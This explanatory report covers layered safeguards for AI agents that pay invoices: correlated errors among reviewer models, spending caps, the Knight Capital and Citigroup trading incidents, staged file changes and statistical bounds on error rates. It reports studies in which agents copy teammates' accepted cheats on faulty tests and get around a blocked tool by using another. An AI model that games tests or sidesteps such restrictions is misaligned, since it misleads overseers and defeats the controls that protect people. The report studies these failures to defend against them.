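*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds the same pattern. Models that failed a question about Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

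Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied decisions closer to a payment approval. They had 28 models approve or reject items such as computer programs and solutions to mathematical problems, and estimated how strongly the models' errors were correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The median was 1.00 when the same model was asked again, so a second opinion from the same model adds almost nothing if it sees the same material. Models from different families averaged about 0.6. After adjusting for ability and type of task, Li and Hai couldn't establish that models from the same family shared more wrong approvals than other models did. Buying the reviewer from another company is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the two models will make independent errors.

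Adding more reviewers soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 people, so some of these errors may be matters of opinion.

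If a company sends a person only the cases on which two models disagree, that person will miss any error on which the models agree. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) reports a triage test with 82,332 cases in which two AI agents were each wrong about a fifth of the time. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. Of the errors that dangerously underrated a case, 90.6% occurred when the agents agreed, so those errors would not have reached a person.

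Good evidence also supports using a different model. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and check solutions. Results improved most when the checker came from another model family and least when a model checked its own work. The gains were largest in mathematics and logic. Stronger models were also better at checking other families' work, which seems to conflict with the finding that stronger models share more errors. Both can be true if a strong reviewer catches more errors overall, but the few it misses are increasingly ones the agent can't detect either.

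### The same evidence, read twice

Two models can also make the same mistake because they have the same information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that using a reviewer from a different model family reduces shared errors in code, but that without an outside specification the reviewer can only compare code with code. If the agent and the reviewer both get the supplier's new account number from the fraudster's email, their agreement is no evidence that the account is genuine.

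The information a reviewer can see may therefore matter more than which company made the model. A copy of the agent's own model that can look up the supplier file has the information needed to spot the forged account, which a different model lacks if it sees only the email. The copy should work in a new conversation, because Khullar and colleagues found that models can be lenient towards their own actions. Simply telling a model that it had written the action had little effect in their experiments.

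To measure how much its two models overlap, a company could give both of them old invoices with known errors and count the errors that both miss. The invoices should include frauds that are hard to detect, because *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that even reviewers with no components in common tend to miss the same hard cases.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

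Agents that share a record of their work can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents to report faulty tests and forbade them to cheat, such as by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

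Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, which the software labelled "accepted" if they passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents copied the same cheat less often when it was labelled "rejected".

These figures come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models tested also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the experiments don't measure how often this happens in an office.

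In one of the experiments, a reviewer running on the same model as the agents approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which is encouraging for automated review. A model that readily cheats as a worker can therefore still recognise cheating as a reviewer, at least when the violation is visible in the work it reads. But the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one there (34%) cheated anyway, although nearly every entry was labelled "rejected".

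Suppose one accounts agent gets a large invoice past a spending limit by splitting it into five payments. If the other agents can read the log, they may do the same, and the reviewer may treat the earlier approvals as permission, as Anthropic's reviewer sometimes did. The company should keep refused attempts and accepted exceptions out of what its agents read. It should also correct mistaken approvals quickly, although this only partly prevents copying. In Vaid's experiments, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

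### A reviewer for the invoice

For the $48,200 invoice, a reviewer model adds little on questions that a program can answer by comparing two records. It is more useful for assessing the supplier's claim that steel has become more expensive. The reviewer could find the contract's clause on price changes and judge whether it covers this increase. A rule could not anticipate the wording of every contract, and people don't have time to reread the contracts behind 200 invoices a day.

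The reviewer could also notice that the supplier's latest email is unusually pushy, but only if it reads the email, which exposes it to the fraudster's story. Anthropic's design hides such text from the reviewer, which prevents this exposure but also removes the warning signs. An accounts department can let the reviewer read the email if the reviewer can hold an invoice or send it to a person, but can never release a payment that a rule has blocked. A fraudster who deceives the reviewer then gains nothing compared with having no reviewer at all, as long as staff don't relax their own checks because the reviewer raised no objection.

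At Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, the reviewer would add about 200 false blocks a year across the company's 50,000 invoices, or roughly one per working day. In the forged-account case, the payment waits whether or not the reviewer finds the email suspicious, because nobody has recorded a call-back to the supplier.

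## What limits the loss when every check has failed?

Validation, rule checks, approvers and reviewer models all serve to separate right actions from wrong ones, and each sometimes fails. A company can also limit the damage without judging any action. For example, a program can stop an agent after $200,000 of payments in a day. The program doesn't separate mistaken payments from genuine ones, so it works even against failures that nobody foresaw, but it also stops genuine payments once the agent reaches the limit.

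### Limits that need no judgement

| Control | Loss it bounds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Damage to systems and records outside the agent's job | Work to maintain permissions, and tasks that stall when the agent lacks access |
| Cap per action | The size of a single mistake | A person has to handle larger payments |
| Daily cap | The total for the day, however many actions it takes | Genuine payments wait on busy days |
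| Rate limit | What the agent can do before someone stops it | Slower work at busy times |
| Retry ceiling | The cost of an endless loop | Some jobs stop that one more attempt would have finished |
| Delay before an action becomes final | Any mistake that someone notices during the wait | Late payments and annoyed suppliers |
| Staged changes | Damage to live records before someone accepts the changes | Time to review, while colleagues work with older data |
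| Separate backups | All data except what is newer than the last copy | Storage, practice restorations and downtime during a real one |
| Reconciliation | Further losses after the first review | Staff time, with no guarantee of getting money back |

Narrow credentials reduce what the other limits have to cover. The accounts agent only needs to read invoices and propose payments, so its credential shouldn't let it edit the supplier file, delete records or change its own caps.

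Rate limits give people time to react. If the agent can send at most 30 payments an hour, and someone takes 20 minutes to notice a fault and stop it, about ten wrong payments go out. Without the limit, the agent might send all of the day's 200 payments in that time.

A limit on retries would have helped with the accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill in a loop. At the average price of its calls, five failed attempts would have cost less than $20. The limit should halt the whole process instead of skipping to the next record, because a broken tool will probably fail on that one too. A post on EngX, a website for engineers, recommends preparing a "safe mode" for such failures, in which the agent can still summarise and draft but can't send or change anything. It also recommends that staff practise switching to it.

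### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock trading has the longest record of automated action under hard limits, including a case in which a limit existed but did not prevent the loss. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, led to a loss of more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules and did not use a language model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the facts in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

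Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight's new code for the router's eight servers reused a switch that had once started an old function called Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one server, and nobody checked the work, so the switch started Power Peg again on that server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete and hadn't retested Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders after it should have stopped.

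In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a cap on trade size would have let nearly all of them through, and only a limit on the total could have contained the loss.

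Knight's unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. At that morning's average pace, the trades would have passed the limit in about a second. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but staff generally didn't read such messages.

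Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly while the router was still trading, which started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With an automatic stop, staff would not have had to find the cause under pressure. Knight already had one, but only for some of one trading group's strategies.

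### The limits that US brokers must set

The SEC already required brokers to have automatic limits. Its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011). Brokers must have controls designed to reject these orders before they reach the market:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a total credit or capital threshold that the broker set in advance
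- orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates

The broker must keep the financial limits under its exclusive control and review the whole system at least once a year. The chief executive must certify that the system complies.

SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the rule covers orders from people as well as computers. Brokers choose their own thresholds, but they should be able to show why they chose each figure and how it meaningfully limits their exposure. A broker with separate control systems also has to coordinate them, because each system could stay within its own limit while the broker's total exposure was too high.

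The rule had applied to Knight for about a year before the loss. The firm's initial review mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly generated prices from test data. It fixed that fault but didn't ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

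FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, continues to find firms with unreasonable thresholds and no record of why they chose them. FINRA also wants firms considering AI agents to think about restricting what the agents can do, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

To learn from Knight's review, an accounts department should assume that the agent has begun to pay every invoice repeatedly. It should then find out which program would stop the agent and how much money the agent would have paid out by then.

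### Warnings and blocks at Citigroup

A mistake at Citigroup's London trading firm ten years later is better evidence of what hard limits can do, because some of the limits worked. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), issued when the two UK regulators fined the firm, both describe the mistaken order.

On 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of shares. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The trader then checked a field that should have shown the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the quantity by a default price of -1 and displayed -58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

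The software responded with 711 warnings in a single window, which showed only 18 lines at a time. A trader could override 646 of them, called soft blocks, but not the other 65, called hard blocks. The soft block on the whole basket didn't show the basket's value, and its message read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling through the list. A final window then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

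The FCA traced what happened to the order, in rounded figures:

| Stage | Value of shares |
|---|---|
| Basket that the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks before trading | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Left free to trade until the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | $1.4 billion |

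The hard blocks stopped more than half of the order, and the soft blocks, which only warned the trader, stopped none of it. This is a single case, and a trader who read the warnings could have cancelled the whole order. But unlike the hard blocks, the warnings depended on the attention of the person who had just made the mistake.

The hard blocks let $196 billion through because they applied to each company's shares, or item, separately. The main block rejected any item above $2 billion, but the average item was about $1.3 billion. A cap on the whole basket would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but nobody had extended it to London. After the incident, the firm capped baskets in London at $4 billion and lowered the cap per item to $250 million. The new basket cap would stop the same order, but it would still allow one up to about 69 times the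 size the trader intended.

Limits can also become outdated. One control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, staff loosened this limit from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. At 5%, it would have suspended more of the order. A company that raises its agent's daily cap for a busy month should have the program restore the old cap automatically.

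Slow trading also limited the loss. The firm's software was spreading the sales over the rest of the day, so when the trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes later, it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. The trader had noticed the mistake on a risk screen. The team on duty that morning hadn't escalated any of 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and another team emailed its concerns 20 minutes after the cancellation.

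Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

### Staged changes and backups

Caps work for payments because a program can add up the amounts. Damage to files is harder to cap, since deleting one important file may be worse than deleting a thousand temporary ones. A company can instead make changes to files easy to undo.

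*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows how often people lack this protection. It analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. A report could have several causes:

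| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Safeguards in the software around the model were too weak or too rigid | 218 |
| The model chose a wrong action, didn't follow an instruction or obeyed planted text | 168 |
| Approval by the user failed | 105 |

In 80 of the reports, or 28%, approval was effectively off because the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, or 11%, the request for approval didn't give enough information. It might show a command such as "python3 setup.py" but not which files the command would change. In 77 reports, an agent could get around a restriction on one tool by using another. For example, it could delete a file with a typed command when the usual deletion tool was blocked.

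Of the reports that show whether the user could recover, 40% describe permanent loss of at least some data, 29% describe damage that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% describe damage that was easy to fix. People are probably more likely to report serious damage than minor damage, so the 40% may overstate how often damage is permanent.

YoloFS is a system that keeps an AI agent's file changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent sees its changes as if they had taken effect, but it can't accept them itself. After each command, YoloFS also saves a snapshot and lists the files that changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS can block access to a sensitive file until the user allows it.

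To test this, the researchers prepared 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program that was supposed to check code for errors also deleted some of it. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to prevent the damage in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the original files were still intact.

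The agent's self-checking probably worked well here because the list of changed files gave it new evidence. The other three tasks were a weaker success, since someone would have had to notice the damage before accepting the changes, and the researchers didn't test whether people would. The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot.

Staging added little inconvenience. With YoloFS, Claude Code succeeded on 99% of 112 routine tasks, compared with 98% without it, and needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. In a realistic speed test, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary file system, except that accepting more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

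The accounts department could stage its work by having the agent prepare ledger entries and payment runs as drafts. The company has to stage payments and emails before they leave its own systems, because staging can't help once a bank has executed the payment or a supplier has received the email.

Backups limit the loss from damage that gets past staging. If the company copies its ledger every night to a place the agent's credential can't reach, it can lose at most about a day's entries. PocketOS lost its live database and its backups to the same command. Version histories can have a similar weakness. Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code, keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

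### The most that the invoice process can lose

Suppose the company caps each payment at $50,000 and the agent's total payments at $200,000 a day. Every morning, a clerk compares the bank's list of payments with the purchase orders and the supplier file. The forged invoice for $48,200 is below the first cap, so it gets paid if every check has failed. If the fraudster sends more invoices for the same amount, the agent can pay four, totaling $192,800, before the daily cap stops the fifth. Whatever caused the failure, undetected payments can total at most $200,000 before the first review.

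This calculation assumes that the agent can spend only one day's allowance between reviews. In general:

```
most that can go out before detection = daily cap × allowances available before detection
```

Several ordinary arrangements would increase the number of allowances:

| Arrangement | Allowances | Most that can go out |
|---|---|---|
| The program renews the allowance only after the morning reconciliation | 1 | $200,000 |
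| The allowance renews at midnight, and the agent also works at night | 2 | $400,000 |
| The same, over a weekend with no reconciliation from Friday morning to Monday morning | 4 | $800,000 |
| Three agents have separate caps, each renewed after reconciliation | 3 | $600,000 |
| Reconciliation misses the error for 20 working days | 20 | $4 million |

The company can avoid the middle three cases by setting one cap for all its agents and renewing it only when the clerk has finished the reconciliation. The cap then fails closed, so payments stop if the clerk is ill and nobody takes over. The cap also won't limit payments that the program doesn't count, such as those the agent makes with another credential it finds for the bank account.

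The case in the last row can happen when the reconciliation relies on the same false record as the payment, such as a supplier file that someone updated from the fraudster's email. The reconciliation will then succeed every morning until the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid. A single forged supplier would normally receive far less than $4 million, but the daily cap no longer guarantees that.

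Even if the clerk finds the error the next morning, the bank may be unable to recall the payment. The law may not help much either. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes legal protections as "murky" when an AI agent makes a financial mistake.

If payments to new or recently changed accounts wait until after the next reconciliation, the clerk can cancel a suspicious one while the money is still in the company's account. The reconciliation then works as a preventive control. Some suppliers that really have changed banks will get their money a day later, which usually does little harm. If a payment is urgent, a person can call the supplier and then release it sooner.

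A cap could also block legitimate payments. The company pays about 200 invoices a day, so a daily cap of $200,000 allows an average of only $1,000 each. If the average is $5,000, the agent will reach the cap after about 40 invoices. Raising the cap to $1 million would let the work continue, but the company could then lose up to $1 million a day. It might be better to keep the $200,000 cap for new and recently changed accounts and set a higher one for accounts that the company has used for years. The lower cap would then rarely interrupt normal work, but the company could still lose up to the higher cap by overpaying its established suppliers.

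Neither the caps nor the delay would expose a false supplier file. To catch one, the clerk could regularly ask suppliers for a statement of what the company owes them, using contact details that predate any recent change. The real supplier's statement would still list the invoice as unpaid, even though the company's own records showed it as paid.

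## How much protection do several checks give together, and when can one be removed?

When a company puts several checks in front of a payment, the number of wrong payments that get past all of them depends on how good each check is and whether the checks miss the same errors. The company may want to drop a check, because every check takes time and stops some good payments. The same two factors determine how much protection it would lose.

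### Multiplying miss rates

If one layer misses 40% of wrong payments, and the next misses half of those that reach it, then 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% get past both. For any number of layers that fail independently:

```
share of errors that passes every layer = m1 × m2 × ... × mk
```

Each *m* is the miss rate of one layer. Layers fail independently if one layer missing an error doesn't change the probability that the next will miss it.

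Suppose 50 of 10,000 payments are wrong, and three layers have miss rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. None of the layers is very good, but together they stop 44 of the 50. Now suppose that 10 of the 50 have a common cause that no layer can detect, such as a forged supplier record that all three rely on. The layers' miss rates are unchanged for the other 40.

| Stage | Wrong payments left if failures are independent | Wrong payments left if 10 share a cause |
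|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 50 | 50 |
| After the layer that misses 0.4 | 20 | 26 |
| After the layer that misses 0.5 | 10 | 18 |
| After the layer that misses 0.6 | 6 | 14.8 |

Measuring each layer accurately doesn't solve the problem. Over all 50 errors, the layers in the last column would have miss rates of 0.52, 0.60 and 0.68. Multiplying the 50 errors by all three rates predicts 10.6 wrong payments, which is still an underestimate.

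Another layer of the same kind wouldn't help much either. A fourth layer with a miss rate of 0.5 would cut the 14.8 only to 12.4, because it can't detect any of the ten forgeries. A phone call to the supplier that exposed nine of them would cut it to 5.8, even if it caught nothing else.

The formula is exact even for layers that fail together if each layer's miss rate is measured only on the errors that earlier layers missed. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, 110 of the 1,053 commands got past both the automated reviewer and the testers, compared with about 100 if the two had failed independently.

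False blocks also accumulate. If each of the three layers independently stops 1% of good payments, together they stop 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. That is 296 of the 9,950 good payments in the illustration, or nearly seven good payments stopped for each wrong one. Overlap helps the company here, because three layers that stop the same good payments still stop only 1%.

### When does a layer count as independent?

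Chemical plant engineers estimate how much protection several safeguards give together with a method called layer of protection analysis. For one accident scenario at a time, they estimate how often the starting event will happen and multiply that frequency by the probability that each layer fails when needed. They count a layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself, doesn't depend on the starting event or any other counted layer, and leaves evidence that an auditor can check.

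For example, a tank may overflow because its level sensor reads too low. An alarm that uses the same sensor doesn't count as protection against this, because it will stay silent. A switch that shuts off the inflow can count if it has its own sensor and valve.

The test applies to one scenario at a time, so the same layer can count against one error and not another. In the accounts department, it gives these results:

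| Layer | Does it count if the agent misreads the amount? | Does it count if the supplier record is forged? |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the purchase order | Yes | No, because the order gives no bank details |
| Comparison with the supplier file | No, because the file gives no invoice amounts | No, because the file contains the forged account |
| Manager who reads only the agent's summary | No, because the summary repeats the mistake | No, because the summary shows an account that matches the file |
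| Call to the supplier on an old number | No, unless the caller also asks about the amount | Yes |

The department has four layers, but only one counts against each error.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, apply similar reasoning from aviation, where no single fault is allowed to cause a catastrophe. They cite the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers hadn't dealt with the failure of a single sensor. They also warn that a safeguard can create new hazards. Engineers who add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay have to consider what happens when that system fails. An accounts department that adds a check should likewise consider what happens to urgent payments when the check fails.

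### Programs that failed together

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and having the versions vote on each result. If the teams made different mistakes, the majority would nearly always be right. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

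Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with a reference version. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

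Even so, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On each of two inputs, eight programs failed. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and some were shared between programs from the two universities. For example, more than one student forgot the same arrangement of points when testing whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a gap in the students' knowledge of geometry, since the specification was clear.

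Knight and Leveson are cautious about what their experiment shows. It covered one fairly short program, and most of the students had little professional experience. The result shows that a calculation based on independence can greatly overstate the protection voting gives, but not that voting is useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately.

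Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Across a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different language or a different company's agent often didn't change which inputs a program got wrong.

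Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two members shared a fault.

More testing can't easily justify the assumption that checks fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify it where failures must be extremely rare. To show directly that two layers together miss fewer than one in a million wrong payments, a company would need to test them on about three million wrong payments.

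### Shared causes in AI processes

AI processes make it easy to add a layer that depends on the same thing as the others:

| What the layers share | How they fail together | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Every check compares the payment with the same forged record | Give one check a source that neither the agent nor an outsider can change |
| Context | The agent and the reviewer model read the same email and believe it | Give the reviewer facts from the company's own records |
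| The agent's summary | The approver never learns what the agent left out | Build the approval request from records and logs |
| The model | The agent and the reviewer have the same blind spots | Use a different model or, where possible, a program |
| Access | The agent can edit the record that a check relies on | Keep that record outside the agent's permissions |

Using several models doesn't remove a bias that they all have. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a study of molecule design in which every model tested underestimated the same property. Changing the models' weights could not correct the error. The paper recommends comparing each model with a trusted reference on the same inputs, because agreement between models overstates their reliability.

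### Results from a deployed system

In November 2026, engineers at the Chinese telecoms company ZTE published one of the most detailed tests of layered controls in business use. *Co-Sight Harness* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that sorted the incident records) describes three processes of more than 200 steps. In the main one, agents turn a customer's requirements into a technical design.

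Probabilities multiply across the steps of a long process, just as they do across layers of checks. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, only about 60% of ten-step jobs will be right throughout. The ZTE team therefore put a check at the end of each activity, with up to three attempts to fix a failure. A program blocks any move between stages that isn't permitted, and agents can't edit the files that control the process. The team also improved how agents search for information.

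On 120 test cases, the share of jobs that finished without human help rose from 50% to 100%, and the average time fell from 440 to 159 minutes. The model stayed the same, but the team introduced the checks, the search tools and the evaluation together, so this comparison can't show which of them mattered.

An activity can also finish even when the work is wrong, because its check may only test whether the required files exist and are long enough. Across the four main activities, the output contained 59% to 78% of the content in the reference answers.

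The team then ran separate experiments to isolate the parts. In one, they removed a part at a time and ran 120 cases 13 times in each arrangement:

| Part removed | Finished without help | Content score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 0.569 |
| Checks on each activity, with rework | 65.8% | 0.531 |
| Saved state and recovery | 70.8% | 0.519 |
| Separate evaluator | 84.2% | 0.582 |
| Search tools | 84.2% | 0.371 |
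| All of them | 50.0% | 0.267 |
| All of them, with longer prompts and more retries instead | 61.7% | 0.336 |

The checks had the largest effect on whether a job finished, and the search tools had the largest effect on its content. Longer prompts and more retries recovered only part of the loss, even with the same token budget as the full system. The losses from removing each part alone add up to about 48 percentage points, but removing all of them together lost only 38, so a company can't find the combined value of its layers by measuring each one separately and adding the results.

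The content score rose slightly when the separate evaluator was removed, which Wang and colleagues attribute to agents overrating their own work. A manager who looked only at that score might mistakenly remove the evaluator, thinking it made the output worse.

These experiments isolate individual parts much better than the deployment does, but they measure whether agents finish documents. They don't measure how often each layer misses a wrong payment or how many harmful actions the layers would stop together.

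### Guarantees and statistical bounds

Some layers don't need a measured miss rate because they prevent a specific error whatever the model does. Samani and Atkeson distinguish such mechanisms from methods that only keep the risk below a chosen level.

An experiment by Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati illustrates the difference between a check that catches every invalid plan and one that misses some. They had GPT-4, a 2023 model, plan how to rearrange a set of blocks, and only 40 of its 100 first plans were valid. A conventional program can check a plan against the rules of the task, so a robot that executes only the plans it approves will never execute an invalid one. When GPT-4 did the checking instead, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans. A newer model would do better, but its users would still have to estimate its miss rate.

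As with FORGE, the guarantee covers only what the program tests, and it holds only if every action goes through the program and the records the program uses are accurate.

When no program can settle a question, a company can sometimes bound the risk. Samani and Atkeson describe a robot planner called KnowNo, which has to work out what a user means by an ambiguous instruction. Its developers collected instructions whose correct actions they knew. A language model scored the possible actions for each instruction, and the developers set a threshold so that the correct action would score above it with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Given a new instruction, the robot acts if only one action scores above the threshold and otherwise asks the user.

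An accounts department could use the same method to decide which price increases a model may accept and which need a person's approval. But the bound only limits the average error rate over many cases, and a 1% error rate would still mean 500 wrong payments out of 50,000. The bound also assumes that new cases resemble old ones. Fraudsters choose their cases deliberately, so a threshold based on last year's honest invoices may not hold for forged ones. A guarantee against a specific act doesn't depend on averages or on new cases resembling old ones.

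### How much evidence does a clean record give?

A company may want to drop a check because the agent has made no mistakes. By the rule of thumb for tests with no failures, its error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The rule comes from the chance of *n* independent cases without an error, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true error rate is *p*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

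```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,  so  p ≈ 3 / n
```

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Any higher error rate would probably have produced at least one error by now.

| Cases without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong payments that this allows in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 |

Five hundred clean cases are therefore weak support for removing a check on payments. An agent that gets one payment in 200 wrong, as in the illustration above, has about an 8% chance of getting 500 in a row right. If one of the 500 is wrong, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 0.95%.

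The bound also assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer catches only 40% of errors, the upper bound from 500 apparently clean cases rises from 0.6% to 1.5%.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing a gradual reduction in checks in a pilot with real patients. The pilot, approved in October 2026, lets an AI system from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne treatments applied to the skin. The contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement of the technology.

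*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review each decision after the system has made it. After that, they check a weekly sample.

If physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription before anyone reviewed it. If physicians check all 500 and find no errors, the upper bound falls to 0.6%, or about one patient in 170.

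Whether this is good enough depends on the harm an error can do. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, which rules out many of the worst mistakes regardless of the error rate. A patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates the skin. The same numbers would be a poor reason to reduce checks on a drug that can cause lasting harm in one dose, or on a payment that nobody can recover.

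An earlier Utah pilot, in which a system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows why it matters whether a company counts checked cases by category or in total. According to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must verify the first 250 renewals of each class of drug. Healthesystems instead describes a first phase of 250 patients in total, followed by 1,000 whose renewals physicians review afterwards. If physicians find no errors in 250 renewals of one class, the upper bound on that class's error rate is 1.2%. If 250 patients were spread evenly over five classes, each class would have only 50 error-free cases, and its error rate could be as high as about 6%.

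Reaching a set number of cases shouldn't automatically trigger the next stage, because some of those cases may contain errors. After 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic, the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the company would have to show consistent safety before leaving the first phase. Ideally, a company would decide before it starts how many errors, and how severe, should keep the full review in place.

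### When the count starts again

The 500 clean cases are evidence about the system that handled them, so if the company changes the model, it has no clean cases for the new one. The new version may be better on average and still fail on a kind of invoice that the old one handled well. Samani and Atkeson recommend re-estimating reliability after every change, including changes in the equipment or documents the model works with.

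Changing the software around the model can matter as much. Wang and colleagues cite research by Huyut in which the same model's compliance with banking rules differed by up to 11.5 percentage points between software setups.

Starting again from zero needn't take long, even for a company that gets a new model every few months, because the company can run each new version on old invoices with known answers before it handles live ones. The ZTE team requires such a test, along with a person's approval, before it changes the instructions and rules that guide its agents. In one of six rounds of changes, the share of relevant material that the system found fell from 45% to 43%, and the team went back to the previous version. Old cases can't show how a new model will respond to new kinds of fraud, so the company should still closely review the new model's first live cases.

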